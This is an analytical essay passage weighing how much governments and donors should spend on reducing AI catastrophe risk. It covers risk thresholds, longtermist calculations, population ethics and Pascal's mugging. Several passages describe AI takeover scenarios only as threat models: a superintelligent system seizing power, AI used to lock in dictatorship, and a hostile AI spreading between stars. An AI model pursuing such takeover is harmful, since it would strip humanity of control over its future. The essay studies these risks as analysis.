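Published risk estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. Most of them run to 2100, while Jones's danger comes within about a decade, so they need converting to risk per decade. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.05 percent per decade if we spread it evenly, which is below the lower threshold of 0.24 percent. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3 percent, or about 0.4 percent per decade, which is above Jones's published threshold but below the corrected one. The concerned group in the later adversarial collaboration gave 20 percent, or nearly 3 percent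 per decade, which is above both.

It is doubtful, though, that the risk is spread evenly over the century. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, as some forecasters now expect, much of the century's risk may fall in this decade, and an estimate of 3 percent by 2100 could pass the corrected threshold on its own. Some estimates also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, a harm that the value of a statistical life doesn't cover.

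### How well the money would work

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that large spending makes sense "even if the probability is 1%". With the units corrected, that claim holds only if safety spending works better than he assumed in the baseline. There is no direct evidence for his assumption, because nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP, or any other sum, would reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

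His assumption about the first dollars spent looks very pessimistic. With US GDP at about $31 trillion, it implies that early spending costs about $9 billion for each microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe) it removes. The cost is far lower if each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of the risk. If total effort so far is worth $1.85 billion, roughly what the main funders expect to give in 2026, then another $1.85 billion would remove 5 percent of a 1 percent risk, which is 500 microdooms at less than $4 million each.

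Averting one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, saves 330 American lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.3 billion to the US government. This is about a third of the cost of averting a microdoom under Jones's assumption and more than 800 times the cost under the doubling assumption. The choice between these assumptions changes the cost by a factor of more than 2,000, so it matters far more than whether a life is valued at $5 million or $15 million.

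Under the doubling assumption, further spending would remain worthwhile up to about $1.5 trillion in total, or $150 billion a year for a decade. The annual figure is close to the $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, that Jones describes in his slides as straightforward to justify. But the case for the next few billion dollars is much stronger than the case for the next trillion, because the estimate applies a guess about one doubling to nearly ten. Spending on that scale would also require more experienced researchers than money can produce in a few years.

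### A package that passes the government's test

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether a particular set of measures is worth its cost. Their package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, for example through prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear diplomacy and AI safety would get at most about $10 billion each.

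Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. They assume that each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people. An American's risk of dying in one in the next decade is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

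They expect the package to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation from there is:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of Americans, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
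4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. The ratio exceeds 20 if the calculation also uses the main official value of life and a 3 percent discount rate.

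Their evidence for the 0.1 points is thin. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger. They think these measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year. This argument doesn't support AI safety work, because there has been no comparable AI disaster to learn from.

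But the AI part of the package also needs a much smaller effect to justify the spending. By the same conservative arithmetic, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 15 in a million. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1 percent per decade, so the money would have to reduce that risk by roughly one part in 700. I'm not certain it would, but this is a far weaker assumption than those used to justify a budget of several percent of GDP.

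Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even for the sake of future generations. A government that treated the loss of future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis asks people to pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization, would then depend on how much present citizens are willing to give for them.

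### When the benefits of AI count too

These calculations estimate how much to spend on making advanced AI safer, assuming it will arrive. In a 2024 thought experiment, summarized in his slides, Jones instead considered how much risk would be worth accepting to have such AI at all. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. People who value each doubling of their consumption equally would accept a 33 percent risk, while those whose satisfaction levels off faster as they get richer would accept 2 percent or less.

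If AI also cured enough disease to halve death rates, even the more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 percent. This is because everyone now alive will die of something, and from a purely personal point of view it matters little whether the cause is cancer or AI. Counting only people now alive therefore strengthens the case for taking risks with AI as well as the case for reducing them.

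Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare whole scenarios in a similar way. Catastrophe in their account requires that transformative AI arrives (p₁) and takes over the main decisions (p₂). Its goals must then either conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃) or go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If each probability is 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner do not try to estimate the true figure. They ask what risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for growth of 30 percent a year under AI control, instead of 1.75 percent with people in charge. The planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year.

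In the preferred case, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. If the planner instead values each doubling of consumption equally, the limit is 45 percent. The limit is lower in the preferred case because satisfaction has a ceiling there, so even unlimited wealth can raise satisfaction only a little.

How much growth can add to people's satisfaction depends on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. The published results imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level. At that ratio, people today already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible satisfaction, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above half a percent. If today's consumption were only 100 times that level, the same formula would give a limit of about 6 percent. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore much less certain than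 it looks, although even 6 percent is below many published estimates of the risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if AI cannot be stopped. Even on the assumption most favorable to taking risks, in which each doubling of consumption counts equally, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the 87.5 percent figure is for removing the risk completely, and they do not estimate how much risk any actual program would remove. Their planner also counts people not yet born, so the result does not rest on present people alone. Discounting limits how much this matters, since if welfare stayed constant, everything after the first 80 years would get only about 9 percent of the total weight.

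### Whether donors need to count future people

A program can be worth funding for a government but still be a poor choice for a donor. If Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. Either cost is well worth paying for a government that values a citizen's life at $7 million or more, but GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000.

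In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the danger to people now alive is still enough to justify work on preventing extinction. He wrote that people under about 50 might be killed by AI along with everyone they know, so they don't first need to be persuaded that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do. He thought that careful people who consider only the next hundred years would rarely choose different projects from those who consider the distant future. He estimated that averting one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, does as much good as giving about $30 million to GiveWell's charities, and he expected that spending the same sum on preventing extinction could probably avert much more than one.

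A critic tested this later the same year by estimating the cost of saving one present life in several ways:

| Work | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 (for a benefit judged equal to a human life) |
| Preventing an engineered pandemic | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's charities | $4,500 |

The AI figure assumes that an extra $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. In expectation, this saves 8 million of 8 billion people for $3 billion, which makes AI safety twelve times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. That seems to support Alexander, but the critic drew the opposite conclusion, because most of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, while GiveWell's estimate is based on years of research. On this view, someone who ranks AI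 safety far above everything else probably needs to care about future people too.

Changes since 2022 show how easily the ranking can flip. According to Growiec and Prettner, the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. If returns are logarithmic, adding $100 million a year to today's $1.85 billion does only about a twentieth as much good as adding it to $50 million did, and the cost per life saved rises to nearly $8,000, which is worse than GiveWell's charities. But if the decisive period lasts five years instead of 30, total spending is a sixth as much, and the cost per life falls to about $1,300. Counting years of life instead of lives would favor the charities somewhat, because bed nets usually save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a global catastrophe.

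If only people now alive count, AI safety work is competitive with the best global health charities but not clearly better. One commenter on the critic's estimates thought that ranking it first probably requires valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, worried that agreement between the two ways of counting might not last. People who join the cause because AI could kill them may also learn how much it could benefit them, for example by greatly extending their lives. If they think the risk is small by comparison, they may decide to speed AI up. Jones's cautious people, who would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction in return for halving death rates, would speed it up.

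## The case that counts future generations

Counting people who could live in the future, as well as those alive now, may raise the value of AI safety work thousands or trillions of times, depending on how many such people one expects.

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and *strong longtermism* is the view that they are the most important feature of our choices. Greaves and MacAskill give the best-known defense of the strong form in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They count everything after about a hundred years from now as the far future. Their argument needs only one way of spending money whose expected far-future benefits are many times larger than the best the same money can do in the near future. Their near-future benchmark is bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

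### The premises and the numbers

The first premise is that the expected number of future people is enormous. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from earlier work, three of which allow for digital life, meaning conscious software:

| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
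| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar system, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenario that someone takes seriously dominates the expected number of future lives. A 0.01 percent chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people adds 10³² expected lives, while a 50 percent chance of having no descendants only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Because they don't want the argument to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) that leaves out space settlement and digital life.

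Their second premise is that people can change the prospects of this future. Most effects of an action fade or become impossible to predict, but some conditions last once the world enters them. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such condition. Permanent control by an AI system is another, because software can copy itself and need never die.

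For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together these give a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion, or one in a trillion per $100. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the last premise, the comparison with bed nets:

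| Use of $100 | Lives, if the future holds 10²⁴ | Lives, if 10¹⁸ | Lives, if 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the restricted estimate, only AI work beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. The AI row also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how well AI safety spending works, so the 1 percent is their judgment. It is fairly cautious, since it implies a cost of $100 million per microdoom, about 25 times the cost if each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of a 1 percent risk.

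At $100 million per microdoom, AI safety work saves people now alive for $12,500 each, three times the cost of saving them with bed nets. If 100 trillion future people also count, the same assumption about effectiveness makes AI safety work 4,000 times more cost-effective than bed nets.

The comparison leaves out any effect of bed nets on the far future, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that in standard models of population, preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective. Suppose, for example, that every family line grows at the same rate forever. Saving one person out of 8 billion then makes every later generation larger by one part in 8 billion, which adds as many expected lives as lowering the risk of extinction by one in 8 billion. Bed nets would keep their threefold advantage over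 AI safety work however many future people there were. This advantage disappears if land, energy or people's own choices limit the population, because the extra family line then makes no lasting difference to its size. The scenarios in the first table all assume such a limit.

The figures also describe the next billion dollars in 2021, when the field was much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their thesis would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best longtermist projects. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Someone can accept that the best use of the next dollar is to protect the far future without accepting that most of society's money should be spent that way.

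### How a constant risk caps the future

A long future gives humanity many chances to die out. Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of centuries is the sum of a geometric series:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

A 20 percent risk per century gives an expected future of four centuries, and a 0.1 percent risk gives 999. At 10 billion people per century, that amounts to 40 billion and about 10 trillion future lives, both below even the restricted estimate.

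In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this model to show that a high risk doesn't make risk reduction more valuable. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f removes f × r of probability, so its value is

f × r × (1/r) = f centuries

The starting level of risk, r, cancels out of the calculation. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk starts at 20 percent or at 2 percent, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future that would be saved. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

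Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures assume a fixed reduction in risk instead of a fractional one, so the result depends on the danger in later centuries. With 10 billion people per century, $100 of AI safety work then does this much good:

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries gained by averting a catastrophe now | Lives per $100 | Compared with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 | 2 times |
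| 1% | 100 | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 400 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 times |

The last row matches the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from AI alone at 0.1 percent or more this century, so that estimate already assumes that the danger falls. Greaves and colleagues reach 10¹⁴ differently, from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for a billion years. If the risk were constant, surviving that long would require it to be below one in a million per century, so their assumption amounts to a 0.1 percent credence that humanity becomes almost perfectly safe.

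Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might restore a very high value to reducing risk. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth half as much as the present century. If the value grows with the square of the distance, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. An institution that lowered the risk by 10 percent in every future century would add only five ninths of the present century's value. The assumption that risk stays high in later centuries keeps all these values small, and they would rise steeply if the risk were low.

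The exception is what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the *time of perils*. On this hypothesis, the risk is high for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f is then worth about

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

where V is the value of the safe period. With a 20 percent risk during the perils and 0.1 percent afterwards, a 10 percent cut is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the first figure rises to 160. Thorstad compares a long time of perils to a 20 percent chance of dying every day for a year. Someone in that position is almost certain to die whatever they do today, so they may as well enjoy the day. Someone who faces the same danger for a single weekend should do a great deal to survive it.

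### Why the danger might pass

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. He replies that the kinds of wisdom people describe would not reduce the risk enough. For instance, some countries hold at least a twentieth of the world's population, so if one of them united with everyone else, it would act on behalf of at most twenty times as many people. Another argument, from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies care less about further consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, while the greatest dangers actually come from technology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

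He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, which he thinks is too complicated for the paper. This is a large omission for AI safety, because many supporters expect safe, very capable AI to protect people from every other danger. Such AI would also shorten the time of perils. If AI ends it within this century, N is 1, and the same 10 percent cut is worth 20 centuries if the later risk is 0.1 percent and 200 centuries if it is 0.01 percent.

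Rethink Priorities, a research organization, listed 18 premises that this case may require, which fall into four groups. First, the risk must be high now, mostly because of AI. Second, aligned AI (AI that pursues the goals people intend) must reduce all risks to a very low level. To do so, it must be able to handle engineered diseases and hostile AI, stay aligned indefinitely, and never come under a bad actor's control. Third, the resulting future must be large and good, including for animals and digital minds. Fourth, it must be right to add up the value of lives without discounting later ones much.

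If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.00038 percent. At 75 percent each, it is 0.56 percent. Rethink Priorities offers these numbers only as an illustration, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are probably connected. For example, an AI able to prevent pandemics could probably also stop a hostile AI. The first five premises describe how AI becomes dangerous, which any estimate of p(doom) already includes, so multiplying p(doom) by all 18 would count them twice. At 75 percent each, the other 13 have a combined probability of 2.4 percent.

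Even a small probability of lasting safety can account for most of the expected value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this reply using two invented figures, a 10 percent chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10 percent chance that humanity achieves it if saved from extinction. Together, these divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which matters little if the starting value is 10²⁴.

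The reply correctly uses the ordinary mean, because each level of later risk belongs to a different possible world. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk will stay at 1 percent per century and a 10 percent chance that it will fall to 0.001 percent. The expected length of the future is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100,000, or about 10,000 centuries. About 99 percent of that comes from the less likely world, and the total again matches the restricted estimate.

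This saves the conclusion but requires people to believe more. A commenter on the reply pointed out that the original argument needed only a dangerous technology and a large future. The repaired version also needs a technology that can remove every other danger, and people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject that assumption. Another commenter thought settling several star systems would be enough, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. That may hold for wars and diseases, but a hostile AI could also travel between stars.

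### Whether rescued worlds reach the large future

Averting a catastrophe this decade saves a vast future only if the rescued world goes on to have one, and one critic of longtermist calculations thinks it usually would not. Reducing extinction risk takes probability away from worlds in which people die out soon. The critic expects nearly all of it to go to only slightly better worlds, such as ones in which people die out a little later, and almost none to the astronomically good ones. Similarly, a pen missing from a desk is probably elsewhere in the house and almost certainly not in another country. The critic also knows of no project whose estimated effects on well-being last more than a few centuries.

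In reply, one reader imagined a new danger that has a 1 percent chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise does nothing. It lowers the expected value of the future by 1 percent, however large that value is, and removing the danger restores that 1 percent. The critic agreed but thought nobody could remove a danger so sudden and so large. The reader also gave the example of childbirth, which takes up about a millionth of a person's life. Good medical care during birth can still add decades, because a baby who survives it usually lives as long as other people.

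The childbirth example identifies what has to be true. The gain from averting a catastrophe is

reduction in risk × chance that a rescued world reaches the large future × value of that future

The critic is right that the middle factor may be lower than the chance for worlds that were never in danger. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an invented example in which a well-run world and a badly run one are equally likely. The well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, an expected value of 19 percent of the best possible. The badly run world has a 38 percent risk and an expected value of 1 percent if it survives. The average of the two expected values is 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 19 to 1 that they live in the badly run world, so the future they saved has an expected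 value of 1.9 percent.

This divides the benefit by about five. Fewer than one rescued world in 4,000 would have to do as well as the average surviving world to cancel a factor of 4,000, and the critic gives no specific reason to expect that in the case of AI. The missing pen is a weak comparison because reaching another country takes a long series of unlikely events, while a civilization that survives its worst danger may need no further luck.

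The objection is stronger against safety work that only postpones the danger. Suppose a new generation of AI systems brings a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in each of the next ten years, after which the danger ends. A world rescued in the first year has only a 39 percent chance of surviving the other nine. If the yearly risk never ends, the rescue adds ten years on average. A method that works on one generation of systems and fails on the next is therefore worth much less to the far future than one that keeps working as systems improve.

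### The power-law objection

The critic also gives a mathematical reason to ignore astronomical benefits. Suppose the benefit b of an action follows a *power law*, with probability density proportional to b^−(1 + α). The tail index α is positive, and a larger α makes very large benefits rarer. Multiplying the density by b gives b^−α, which shrinks as b grows. The critic concludes that very large benefits add a negligible amount to the expected value.

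That conclusion holds only if α is above 1. The quantity b^−α is the contribution per unit of b, and the range of astronomical benefits contains far more units. Between 1 and 10 there are nine, but between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ there are nine hundred billion billion. To compare one order of magnitude with another, we have to multiply by b again, which gives b^(1 − α). This grows with b if α is below 1, stays level if α is exactly 1, and shrinks if α is above 1. If benefits range from 1 to 10²⁴, the share of the expected value that comes from benefits above 10 billion is as follows:

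| Tail index α | Share from benefits above 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99999% |
| 0.9 | 96% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 1.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.00000001% |

A small change in α around 1 therefore determines whether someone can safely ignore the largest outcomes, and nobody has measured α for the future of humanity.

The risk per century gives some idea of the tail index, α. If the risk is known and constant, the chance of surviving n centuries falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law, so extremely long futures add almost nothing. Suppose someone instead thinks the risk is constant but considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Their chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), which has a tail index of 1. They should expect only about 16 centuries of survival over the next billion years, plus 2.3 more each time the horizon becomes ten times longer. If they give extra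 weight to risks close to zero, because they think safety may be achievable, α drops below 1 and the longest futures dominate. Population growth also lowers α. If the population rises in proportion to time, total lives grow with the square of the duration, so a tail index of 1 for centuries becomes 0.5 for lives.

The critic's argument thus depends, like Thorstad's, on whether the risk might fall to nearly zero and stay there. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that any doubt about such a model matters. Someone who is 90 percent sure that α is 2 and gives 10 percent to 0.5 has an expected benefit of about 10¹¹ units, almost all of it from the case where α is 0.5. A commenter answered that in ordinary life the expected payoff of an offer often falls as the promised reward rises, and saw no reason why astronomical offers should be different. This reasoning is sensible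 for promises from strangers, who can name any number, but it applies less well to the size of the future, which people estimate from the lifetime of stars.

### Whether it is bad if people are never born

All these figures depend on counting the absence of a happy person as a loss. On the *total view* in population ethics, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so extinction loses the value of every good life that would have followed. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not made worse off. Greaves and colleagues describe this as caring about improving lives but not about creating good ones.

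Someone who holds a person-affecting view can still think extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it would kill. But the view counts only the benefits to people now alive, so the factor of 10¹⁴ no longer applies. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about cost, preventing extinction is then less cost-effective than distributing bed nets.

Greaves and colleagues answer that AI safety work keeps much of its long-run value on this view, because AI could also shape the lives of people who will exist in any case. For example, people might survive for many thousands of years under AI systems that treat them badly, and preventing this would improve lives without adding any. But this answer works only for some person-affecting views, because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A different AI policy would lead different couples to meet and have children at different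 times. After some generations, nobody alive under the bad systems would have existed under the good ones, so the bad policy would not be worse for any of them. Judging the bad policy worse therefore requires comparing the well-being of different people.

Other moral views also change the numbers. If only the average well-being of all lives matters, more lives at the same level add nothing. If only lives above some threshold add value, a future of barely happy people may be worth nothing or less. Discounting later lives at 0.1 percent a year has the same effect as a small constant risk, making even an endless future worth only ten undiscounted centuries. Greaves and colleagues reject this kind of discounting because they think we should clearly save two people from torture in a hundred years' time rather than one person in ten years' time. Rethink Priorities notes that a flat discount weakens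 the argument much less. If every future life counts for 1 percent of a present one, 100 trillion future lives still count as a trillion present ones.

People who are unsure about population ethics might average over moral views as they would over possible worlds. Someone who gives the total view a 10 percent chance of being right would then count a tenth of the astronomical value that future generations have on that view. This is harder to justify than averaging over risks, because the risks in different worlds are all probabilities of the same event, but there is no common unit for how much a life matters on two different moral views.

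### Futures worse than extinction

A large future is worth saving only if it is good on balance. If good and bad futures would be equally large and equally intense, a 60 percent chance of a good one has 20 percent of the expected value of a certain good future. At 50 percent the expected value is zero, and below that preventing extinction does harm in expectation. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate about whether to prioritize survival or a better future, one participant thought the future was probably positive but not robustly so. Another thought altruists should concentrate on keeping the future from being full of suffering.

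This weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill describe two AI catastrophes, neither of which has to leave the universe empty. In one, a superintelligent system takes power and settles other stars in pursuit of its goals, perhaps with a huge workforce of AI systems that can suffer. In the other, a dictator uses AI to crush all opposition and then hands control to a system that will enforce the same ideology forever. A pessimist who sees no point in prolonging human history still has strong reasons to prevent both. Optimists about digital minds may consider some takeovers less important to prevent, because if the AI systems that replaced us had good lives, the loss would be smaller than the figures for extinction suggest.

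The long-run loss from human extinction also depends on whether another species or aliens would take our place. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization if humans alone died out, and about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Extinction by a pandemic might therefore destroy less long-run value than the standard figures imply. A hostile AI that spread between the stars would use up the resources those successors needed, so extinction caused by AI could be much worse in the long run than extinction caused by a pandemic.

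### Surviving or improving the future

MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, have since argued that longtermists pay too much attention to survival. They approximate the expected value of the future as

S × F

where S is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future and F is the value we can expect if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill uses 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F, which are close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent of the best feasible value. Raising F to 100 percent would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to only 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

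The ratio depends heavily on the guesses for S and F. It is 1.9 if S is 65 percent and F is 50 percent, and 9,801 if S is 99 percent and F is 1 percent. It also depends on Forethought's demanding definition of the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what someone thinks possible. A world that almost everyone alive today would call a utopia might score 10 percent or less by that standard.

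The factor of 36 measures the relative size of the problem, not how much good more work would do. If the two problems received equal attention, improving the future would still be the better cause as long as doubling the effort on it solved more than 1/36 as large a share of the problem as doubling the effort on the other would. Forethought guesses that this work is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, which would lower that threshold further. But it regards tractability as the weakest part of its case. A single company or foundation can pay for research on controlling AI, while rights for digital minds or rules for settling space need laws and often treaties. New fields also take years to produce results. Forethought thinks the work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, but the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast is that it will arrive sooner than that.

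Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how a policy of minimizing existential risk can go wrong. Suppose creating a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian rule and make all later civilization 5 percent less valuable. The expected value of the future would fall from 99 percent of its full value to 95 percent, but someone who considered only existential risk would still create the government.

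Concentrating on survival makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. This could be true if any decent civilization gradually adopts the best values. Forethought doubts this, because a dictator or a whole society might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post about the Forethought article, defended a weaker claim, that most ways of locking in a worse future leave less than a tenth of the value. Preventing them would then still resemble preventing a catastrophe.

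Survival could also be the priority within longtermism if value has an upper limit that a happy world of a hundred billion people would nearly reach. Few of us would trade such a world for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent risk of extinction. But people who accept a limit that low also have to give up the figures of a trillion lives per $100, since filling the galaxy would add little value to a happy Earth. Longtermism would then have a much smaller advantage over work that helps people today.

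Much AI safety work affects both survival and the quality of the future, but the balance varies by project. Forethought wants advanced AI both to accept correction and to have good values, and it wants to prevent small groups from using AI to seize power. A technique that makes AI systems obey whoever runs them lowers the risk of an AI takeover, but a dictator could use it just as effectively.

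## Whether tiny chances of enormous value should guide action

Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $5 spent on AI safety work has about a one in 20 trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the future could hold 10²⁴ lives, the expected benefit is 50 billion lives, several times the number of people on Earth. But the $5 will almost certainly make no difference. Many people suspect that a calculation with this result contains a mistake, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to identify one.

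### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. Yudkowsky was considering a formal rule that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe, the stranger can raise the stakes much faster than the rule lowers the probability. If an AI followed the rule and maximized expected value, threats like this would determine everything it did. Yudkowsky was sure he wouldn't pay but couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

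Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with numbers small enough to multiply. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises a large reward tomorrow. Pascal replies sensibly that the more someone promises, the less likely they are to deliver. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected gain

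1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have kept his wallet by sticking to his earlier reply. If he had continued to lower his probability at least in proportion to the size of the promise, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected instead that paying might be as likely to cause the threatened deaths as to prevent them. Yudkowsky had already answered that the two chances would have to cancel exactly, because any difference between them is still enormous when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

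Both objections depend on the mugger's story being ridiculous. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. That argument is uncomfortably close to the $5 calculation.

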